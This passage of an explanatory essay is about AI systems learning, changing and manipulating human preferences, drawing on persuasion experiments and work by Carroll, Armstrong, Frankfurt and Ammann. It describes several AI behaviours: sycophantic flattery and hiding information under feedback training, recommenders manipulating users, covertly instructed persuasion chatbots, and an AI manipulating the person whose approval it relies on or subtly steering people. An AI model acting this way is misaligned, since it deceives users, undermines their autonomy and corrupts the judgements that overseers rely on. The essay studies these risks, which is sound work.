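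- A privileged self: pick one cognitive state as the right judge, such as the person when she is calm and well informed. Evans and colleagues did something like this when they treated Nora-style impatience as a bias. The results depend entirely on picking well, and a system that picked the ambitious Derek would make him miserable.
- Unambiguous improvement: act only in ways that every self the person could become rates at least as highly as inaction. Among those plans, choose one that can't be made better for one self without being worse for another. This guarantees that no self is worse off, but it also gives every self a veto. The tired Diana can block all nudges, including those that the energetic Diana would thank the trainer for.

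Most of these comparisons need a baseline in which the system does nothing, which is hard to define for some systems. A news feed has to show people something, and whatever it shows may influence them. The model also assumes the system knows every reward function the person could have and how each action would change it. Carroll and colleagues argue that this assumption strengthens their conclusion, because the choice between selves remains difficult even with perfect information.

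They conclude that designers must accept either a system that often does nothing or the risk of misjudging which influence is acceptable. They still think acceptable assistants may be possible, since people manage to help friends whose preferences change, even though they have no theory of how to do it.

### What feedback and clicks reward

Several common ways of training AI resemble the faulty notions. Developers often ask people to compare a language model's answers, then train it to produce the kind they prefer. People judge an answer after reading it, so Carroll and colleagues see this training as close to scoring by final preferences. A model can do well by giving good answers, but also by flattering the reader, sounding authoritative or hiding information. Carroll and colleagues cite research that found such flattery, known as sycophancy, in language models.

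Recommender systems usually count clicks or other engagement as it happens, which is closer to moment-by-moment scoring. Russell argues that these systems will learn to manipulate people so that their clicks become easier to predict, and that this may add to political extremism. Bob's case shows that a system that looked far enough ahead would have an incentive to do this, but not that any real system has found a way. Carroll and colleagues call it an open question whether existing recommenders have discovered harmful long-term strategies. The Twitter audit found that the tweets chosen by the algorithm left readers feeling slightly worse about their political opponents, but it surveyed them about each tweet at the time, so it can't show a lasting change.

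### How well AI persuades people

Experiments on persuasion give more direct evidence that AI can change minds. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) had people discuss British political issues by text with either an AI model or a human persuader. Participants rated their agreement with a policy from 0 to 100 before and after the discussion. Compared with a chat about an unrelated topic, champion debaters raised agreement by 8 points and AI raised it by about 13. The debaters had chosen the issues, prepared for about eight hours and competed for cash prizes.

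Much of the AI's advantage seems to have come from how much information it gave. It made about 37 checkable claims per conversation. When the researchers limited it to the length and speed of human messages, it made about 12 and did no better than debaters who had practised against it. Inaccurate claims were about as strongly correlated with persuasion as accurate ones, and participants mostly couldn't tell the two apart.

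AI also affected how much people gave to charity. In another experiment, participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Professional fundraisers raised the average donation by 7 pence and AI raised it by 21.

These effects mostly faded. When the researchers contacted participants from the political experiments again five to ten months later, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders no longer had a detectable effect. After about four and a half months, the researchers also found no detectable effect on a new decision about donating.

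People may also defend their views less against an AI. *From People to Prompts* (Tomaino, 2026) describes experiments in which people debated questions such as whether morning or evening exercise is better. A language model wrote all the replies, but some participants thought they were talking to a person. Those who thought they were talking to an AI argued back less and changed their minds more, apparently because they saw no point in trying to persuade it.

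### Eight weeks of covert persuasion

In all these experiments, researchers arranged the persuasive conversations, but an assistant in daily use may rarely have an opportunity to persuade. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, built a chatbot with features like those of the popular ones and had 3,160 American voters use it. After four weeks, the researchers secretly instructed some participants' chatbots to argue against their user's view of universal basic income, a regular payment from the government to everyone. The chatbots were to do this only when the subject fitted naturally into the conversation, and at most once per conversation.

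Eight weeks of this moved opinions by 0.034 standard deviations, which the researchers estimate would shift a vote on a payment of $1,500 a month by 1 percentage point. Other participants used an ordinary chatbot for the eight weeks and then had a single openly persuasive conversation, which moved their opinions by 0.36 standard deviations, or 21 points.

The main reason for the difference seems to be that the subject seldom came up. After five weeks, only a third of the participants with the persuasive chatbot had seen it mention basic income. The researchers then added an economics story to everyone's daily news and suggested economic conversation topics, which raised the figure to 60% by the end. Even if the whole effect came from those 60%, the average effect among them would be only about 0.06 standard deviations. In a separate test, participants had to discuss social media with a chatbot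 that covertly favoured it. That moved opinions by 0.17 standard deviations, and 0.10 remained three weeks later.

This is good evidence that a chatbot can't easily shift its users' politics by dropping hints. It fits Tadepalli's argument in *Where is all the AI persuasion?* (2026) that there is no evidence so far of powerful AI persuasion outside studies. It is less reassuring about preferences that come up all the time. An assistant that plans someone's meals could influence her tastes every day, and one that recommends films or jobs has many more chances to influence people than a chatbot that can only do so when someone mentions basic income. The chatbot in the experiment also followed a fixed instruction, and a system trained for months on what changes people's behaviour might find better methods.

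### Whether a new opinion is a new preference

None of this shows that AI changed what people ultimately want. Someone may support a basic income because she wants to reduce poverty. If a chatbot convinces her that a basic income would push up rents and leave the poor no better off, she will oppose it, but she will want to reduce poverty as much as before. In the terms used for Nora's lunch, she has new information, which may be false, rather than a new preference.

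One way to tell whether an AI has changed someone's preferences or only their beliefs is to correct the information and see whether their opinion changes back. In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) had nearly 4,000 Americans discuss a conspiracy theory they were unsure about with a language model that argued for or against it. The model could raise belief as well as lower it, but later corrections reversed the rise. This is what one would expect if the model had changed people's beliefs but not their preferences.

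Hackenburg and colleagues' results also suggest a change in beliefs, since persuasion rose with the number of factual claims. But facts can also persuade by drawing attention to an issue. Someone who has just read a dozen facts about child poverty may give it more weight than usual for an hour, even if she already believed them all. Her donation would then reflect what was on her mind, and the effect would fade, as it did in the experiment. To find a change in preference, researchers would have to get people who had and hadn't been through the persuasion to agree on the facts, then see months later whether the two groups still chose differently.

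When an AI changes someone's opinion by giving reasons, it can be hard to tell whether the new opinion is the person's own. Simon (2026), in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet*, distinguishes persuasion, which gives people reasons they can inspect and reject, from manipulation, which relies on deceiving them. This distinction is hard to apply in practice. Hackenburg and colleagues' participants could inspect the AI's reasons, but they could rarely tell which of its facts were wrong.

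Even a brief change of opinion can mislead an assistant that learns preferences from what people say. Suppose 40% of its users support a policy, and it argues for the policy in a conversation that moves support by 21 points, as in Velez and colleagues' experiment. If it asks them only afterwards, it will find 61% in favour and may conclude that most of its users want the policy, even though its own arguments created that majority. CLIPS avoided a similar mistake by not treating the robot's own actions as evidence of what the person wanted. An assistant that gives advice would also have to allow for the effect of that advice on everything people later say and do. To do that, it would need to estimate what they would have wanted without the advice, which it could do from their answers before the conversation or from similar people it had never advised.

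## Preferences about one's own preferences

Many people would want an AI system to nudge the tired Diana but leave Bob alone, even though both gave it the same scores. One reason may be that the scores leave out what Diana and Bob think of their own preferences. Even on the sofa, Diana might say she wishes she felt like exercising, while Bob doesn't wish he enjoyed conspiracy theories. In his summary of Russell's book, Rohin Shah mentions the idea that a machine could learn such meta-preferences and use them to decide which ways of changing people are acceptable.

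### Wanting to want something

In *Freedom of the Will and the Concept of a Person* (1971), the philosopher Harry Frankfurt compares two men who are addicted to the same drug and take it. One hates his craving and wants to resist it. The other, whom Frankfurt calls a wanton, may have desires that conflict with his craving, but he doesn't care which one he acts on. An observer who recorded only when each man took the drug might see no difference between them. But an assistant that hid the drug could help the first man, while it would only annoy the second.

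Frankfurt thought that only beings who care which of their desires they act on are persons. An objection in lecture notes from MIT OpenCourseWare is that an adult who didn't care would surely still be a person. Frankfurt's distinction between wanting to have a desire and wanting to act on it is more useful to an observer. He imagines a therapist who wants to feel a craving for the drug his patients are addicted to, so that he can understand them, but doesn't want to take it.

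The philosopher Richard Jeffrey put such cases into symbols in *Preference Among Preferences* (1974). If S is smoking, A is abstaining and > means "ranks above", a reluctant smoker has

S > A, but (A > S) > (S > A).

A smoker might prefer smoking to abstaining but wish she preferred abstaining. This can look incoherent, because if she ranks smoking higher, she should be glad of a preference that leads her to smoke.

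The puzzle disappears if she ranks whole situations, including what she feels in them. Suppose abstaining without a craving is worth 10 to her, smoking is worth 6, and abstaining while she craves a cigarette is worth 4. While she has the craving, she is better off smoking. But a pill that removed it would be worth 4 to her, because she would then abstain and get 10 instead of 6.

Amartya Sen proposed in the 1970s that people can rank entire preference rankings. He was thinking mainly of morality. Someone may have one ranking that reflects her own welfare and another that gives more weight to other people, and may think the second is better without living by it. He also mentioned people who wish they liked vegetarian food more. Even three meals can be ranked in 6 ways without ties, and those 6 rankings can be ranked in 720 ways. Sen didn't think people needed a complete ranking of rankings,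 and an observer could hardly infer one.

### Wanting to change only in certain ways

A person can also care about how she comes to want something. Franklin, Ashton and colleagues (2022), in *Recognising the importance of preference change*, give the example of people who have racist instincts and wish they didn't. Such a person has a view about which preferences to have. She may also care how her preferences change, and refuse to let anyone remove her instincts with hidden messages. Franklin and colleagues call this second view a preference-change preference. They cite the argument that hidden influence interferes with people's autonomy because it leaves them unable to understand why they want what they want.

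Someone can care about how her preferences change without caring what they become, and vice versa. A voter may not mind which political views she ends up with, provided that she reaches them through evidence and argument. Parfit's nobleman cared mainly about which views he would end up with.

Russell's suggestion relies mainly on people's views about how their preferences should be allowed to change. The advantage of using these views is that a machine would need to know only which ways of changing her preferences a person accepts, rather than what she ought to want in twenty years.

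### Armstrong's plan for combining preferences

In 2019 Stuart Armstrong published a research agenda for turning one person's preferences and meta-preferences into a utility function, a rule that assigns a number to every possible world. The Future of Life Institute's podcast interview *Synthesizing a human's preferences into a utility function with Stuart Armstrong* (2019) describes the approach as a kind of inverse reinforcement learning that leaves most of the inference to the AI but requires people to supply the right assumptions.

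Armstrong's main assumption is that preferences are found in people's mental models, where they imagine outcomes and judge some better than others. He makes it because he and Mindermann had shown that behaviour alone can't separate a reward function from a planner. The plan then has roughly six steps:

1. **Collect partial preferences.** A partial preference compares situations that differ in one respect. Someone going to see a film may prefer to take a friend, and almost nothing else in the universe affects that judgement.
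2. **Fill the gaps with short questions.** Most of the time people aren't thinking about most of what they care about. The AI works out how they would answer simple hypothetical questions, and avoids long ones that could talk them into something.
3. **Generalise.** The AI groups similar judgements and extends them to new cases. A fear of one dark alley might become a general dislike of violence and theft.
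4. **Weigh and combine.** Each preference gets a weight that reflects its strength. By default, the AI adds up preferences about the world, but combines preferences about what sort of person to be in a way that avoids sacrificing any of them.
5. **Apply meta-preferences.** These raise or lower the weights of the preferences they are about.
6. **Adjust the method and check the result.** A person may have views about the procedure itself, for example that simple values should count for more. The designers also check that the result isn't a disaster.

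The different treatment in the fourth step can change the answer. Suppose one way of life scores 10 for honesty and 0 for kindness, and another scores 4.5 for each. Adding the scores favours the first by 10 to 9, but comparing only each one's lowest score favours the second by 4.5 to 0. Armstrong suggests a smoothed version of this latter rule because he thinks people's ideas of who they are are more fragile than their other preferences.

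Nora's bedtime illustrates the fifth step. Suppose her wish to watch television has a weight of 6 and her wish to be rested a weight of 5, so television wins. She also wishes she cared less about television. If this meta-preference is strong enough to cut the weight of television by a quarter, to 4.5, rest wins, but if it cuts the weight by only a tenth, to 5.4, television still wins. Armstrong doesn't let a meta-preference win just because it is about other preferences, so a vague wish to be different doesn't necessarily override a strong desire.

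He aims for an adequate result, since people's preferences conflict too much for any single method to be the correct one. He told the Future of Life Institute that if small changes to the procedure led to disaster, something would be wrong with the whole approach. The first step may be the hardest, because nobody can yet read a partial preference from a brain. For now, an AI would have to rely on what people say when they have no reason to lie, and on what they do.

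### Behaviour that might reveal a meta-preference

Some choices are so easy that almost nobody gets them wrong. Russell points out that if someone takes a $1,000 bill over a lump of coal, it would be silly to conclude that she really wanted the coal. He thinks an observer can start from such cases and work towards harder ones. But people rarely get to choose between preferences so directly. For example, nobody can offer a person a pill that would end her wish to watch television at midnight.

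Regret provides some evidence of people's preferences about their own preferences. Russell mentions people who lose their temper and later wish they hadn't. However, someone may regret shouting only because she lost a friend over it, and still be content to be an angry person.

Better evidence comes from people who risk their own money to restrain themselves. *Put Your Money Where Your Butt Is* (2010), by Xavier Giné, Dean Karlan and Jonathan Zinman, describes a savings account that a bank in the Philippines offered to a random group of smokers. Those who accepted deposited money for six months and then took a urine test. The bank returned the money if they passed and gave it to charity if they failed. Someone who was happy to smoke would have had little reason to sign up.

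Of the smokers who received the offer, 11% accepted. The whole group, including those who declined, was 3 percentage points more likely to pass the test than smokers who received no offer, and the effect persisted in surprise tests a year later. If the offer helped only those who accepted it, it raised their chance of passing by about 3/0.11 = 27 percentage points.

That 11% is small compared with the 68% of adult smokers in the United States who said in a 2015 government survey that they wanted to stop, though the two countries differ. The gap doesn't show that most of these people are insincere, because many smokers who want to stop might still refuse the contract. Suppose 40% of smokers sincerely want to be rid of the habit and a quarter of them would sign, while 2% of the others would sign, perhaps to please the bank's staff. Then about 11% sign in total. An observer can be 89% sure that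 a smoker who signs is sincere. But among those who refuse, 34% are sincere, only slightly less than the 40% the observer started with.

A smoker who sincerely wants to quit may refuse the contract for many reasons. She may be unable to spare the money, or may doubt that she can pass the test. She may also be naive in the economists' sense, like Alice on her way past the doughnut shop, and expect to quit without a contract.

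The economists Hunt Allcott, Matthew Gentzkow and Lena Song studied a milder form of restraint among about 2,000 American smartphone users in *Digital Addiction* (2022). They let some participants set limits on their future app use. Over 12 weeks, this reduced their time on social media, YouTube and web browsers by 22 minutes a day, or 16%, although nobody paid them to set limits. The researchers estimate that self-control problems cause 31% of social media use. Like Evans and colleagues' work on temptation, this estimate treats what people want in advance as the standard.

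Other participants received money for using the apps less. They cut their use by 56 minutes a day while the payments lasted, and in the three weeks afterwards they still used the apps 19 minutes a day less than people who had received no payments. Using the apps seems to make people want to use them more. The results also suggest that people mostly overlook this when they decide how much to use their phones, so they may be changing their own preferences without having any view about the change.

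Neither experiment quite shows a preference about preferences. A smoker who signs the contract wants to smoke less, but she may not mind wanting to smoke. An observer could distinguish not wanting to act on a desire from not wanting to have it by offering people a choice between a lock, which stops them from acting on the desire, and a cure, which removes it. Frankfurt's therapist would choose the lock, because he wants to keep the craving. The reluctant smoker would choose the cure, because abstaining with a craving is the worst outcome for her.

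Even if Nora takes a course that dulls her taste for late television, she might be doing it only to be rested. The observer could offer the course again after she starts the job that lets her sleep until noon, when late nights no longer make her tired. If she still wants the course, she probably objects to the desire itself, or to the kind of evening it gives her.

### When the higher preference is the worse guide

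A person's meta-preferences can be less wise than her ordinary ones, although they seem wiser in the case of the unwilling addict. In 1974, the philosopher Jonathan Bennett discussed a famous example from Mark Twain's novel about Huckleberry Finn. Huck helps his friend Jim escape from slavery, but he has grown up believing that this is theft, and he reproaches himself for being too weak to turn Jim in. A machine that strengthened whichever desires Huck approved of would help him betray his friend.

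Armstrong's weights might favour protecting Jim, since Huck's affection for him is strong, but they don't guarantee it. His method removes preferences that rest on factual mistakes but isn't designed to remove cruel ones, so a committed bigot would get a bigoted utility function.

Some professed meta-preferences are insincere. Armstrong gives the stereotype of a preacher who condemns homosexuality but sleeps with men. He may preach this because he sincerely wishes to be different or because he wants to keep his job. Offering him a private way to change would not fully settle which is true, because he might accept out of fear of discovery. Even a sincere wish could come from years of other people's disapproval, and an assistant that helped him act on it might do him great harm.

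Calm reflection doesn't provide a neutral standard either. Many theories say that a person's true preferences are those she would have if she were well informed and had time to think. Franklin and colleagues reply that choosing this standard is itself a meta-preference, and that some people feel most themselves when they are emotional.

### Where the levels end

If a meta-preference can be wrong, perhaps a preference about meta-preferences should correct it, and so on without end. Frankfurt replied that a person can commit herself to a desire so decisively that no further question arises. In 1975 the philosopher Gary Watson objected that a desire about a desire is still only a desire, and that Frankfurt hadn't explained why it should have special authority.

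Armstrong's plan avoids an endless series of levels by ordering them so that each meta-preference may refer only to preferences at lower levels. *Some Comments on Stuart Armstrong's "Research Agenda v0.9"* describes the AI as starting at the top and updating its procedure after each level. This works only if there is a top level, and something other than the person's preferences has to determine how to combine the ones there. Armstrong uses default rules, which the designers choose. He also admits that he has no full solution for preferences that refer to themselves. For example, someone may think that simple principles should count for less, which is itself a simple principle.

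Another way to stop would be to let a person keep revising their values by their own standards until they approve of the values they have. Armstrong distrusts this because the final values could be very different from the original ones. For example, someone could end up caring only about counting blades of grass and be glad to be like that. He therefore wants the result to stay close to the preferences the person started with.

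### Manipulating the judge

An AI that needs someone's approval to change her preferences could start by changing what she approves of. For example, an assistant could persuade its user that any change is fine as long as she enjoys it, and then change her in almost any way she enjoys, with her approval. Carroll and colleagues' eight notions of alignment have a similar problem when a system can influence the version of the person whose evaluations it relies on.

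Meta-preferences seem necessary for recognising manipulation. *New year, new research agenda post* considers an AI that assumes people can't be manipulated. If people give high ratings to flattering lies, this AI will infer that they love being deceived. To avoid this error, it has to take into account that they would disown those ratings. But their meta-preferences are reliable only if nobody has manipulated them too.

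One way to avoid this circularity is to record people's meta-preferences before the AI can influence them. Armstrong's short questions serve the same purpose. However, the wording of a question can still affect the answer. *Constructive Alignment* (Kanwal and Tran, 2026) cites the finding that people like a medical treatment more when they hear how many patients survive than when they hear how many die, although the numbers are equivalent. Similarly, someone might answer differently if asked whether she wants AI to "help her grow" than if asked whether she wants it to "alter her values".

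Early answers also risk lock-in. A commenter on *A theory of human values* worries that Armstrong's method would fix people's values before anyone has worked out how to think well about them, and would worry less if it were applied to a professional philosopher. Armstrong acknowledges that many people see moral growth as part of who they are, and suggests that a finished utility function could leave some room for change, even at some loss of efficiency.

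Most people would probably also reject a machine's account of what they really prefer, partly because it came from a machine. Armstrong suggests involving them in building the utility function. He also raises the possibility that, if the resulting utility function were known to be safe, the AI might subtly steer people towards accepting it. Many people have meta-preferences against that kind of hidden influence.

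### Judging a change by how it happened

The researcher Nora Ammann argues in *The Value Change Problem* that AI systems should neither cause illegitimate changes in people's values nor prevent legitimate ones. In her view, whether a change is legitimate depends on how it comes about.

Ammann compares people who all come to love jazz. Daniel dozes off at a concert but suspects he is missing something, so he spends weeks listening to jazz until he enjoys it. Elsa joins a cult that reveres jazz and uses drugs and psychological pressure to make its members love it. Finley watches one recommended video after another and ends up obsessed. Since the new value is the same each time, any objection to Elsa's case has to be about the process. Ammann judges the process by how far the person directs the change and whether they can slow, stop or redirect it.

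The table applies three tests of this kind to her cases and to the decision to have a child.

| Change | Informed? | Voluntary? | Reversible? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Daniel studies jazz | Mostly | Yes | Yes |
| Finley follows recommendations | Partly | Partly | Probably |
| Elsa joins the cult | No | Only at first | Hardly |
| Someone becomes a parent | Partly | Usually | No |

Becoming a parent is hard to reverse, and on Paul's account nobody can be fully informed about it beforehand. Yet few people would call the resulting change in preferences illegitimate. The tests therefore can't all be strict requirements, and somebody has to decide how much each one counts. Ammann accepts that her standard would rule out some good changes, such as pressing a button that instantly made everyone peaceful. She thinks preventing much worse changes justifies this.

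It can be hard to tell whether an AI should follow a change in someone's preferences. *Moral Change or Noise?* (2025) considers people whose moral judgements shift over time, and suggests that an AI should follow the shift if the later answers come from thinking through all the information. If they come from haste or tiredness, it might do better to ignore them. An observer can't tell which of these caused the shift from the answers alone.

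Childhood poses a more basic difficulty. Russell observes that newborns lack the rich preferences of adults, and thinks people partly acquire theirs, without choosing to, by absorbing whatever would explain the behaviour of those around them. Kanwal and Tran add that schools and health campaigns shape preferences on purpose, and cite research on how inequality shapes what women want from work and family life. A woman whose parents taught her to obey her husband may sincerely endorse obedience, and may accept only changes that leave it intact. An assistant that follows her views about change helps to preserve the effects of her upbringing, but overriding those views is what the tests are supposed to prevent.

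The process tests still have a practical advantage because people who disagree about values can often agree about methods. Someone who hates jazz can see what is wrong with the cult and has no reason to stop Daniel. An assistant could also apply the tests without a theory of anyone's true preferences. A film service could tell a viewer that people who follow its suggestions tend to watch more, ask whether she minds, and pause the suggestions now and then to see whether she wants them back. The pauses might have to be long, since the phone users were still behaving differently three weeks after their payments stopped.
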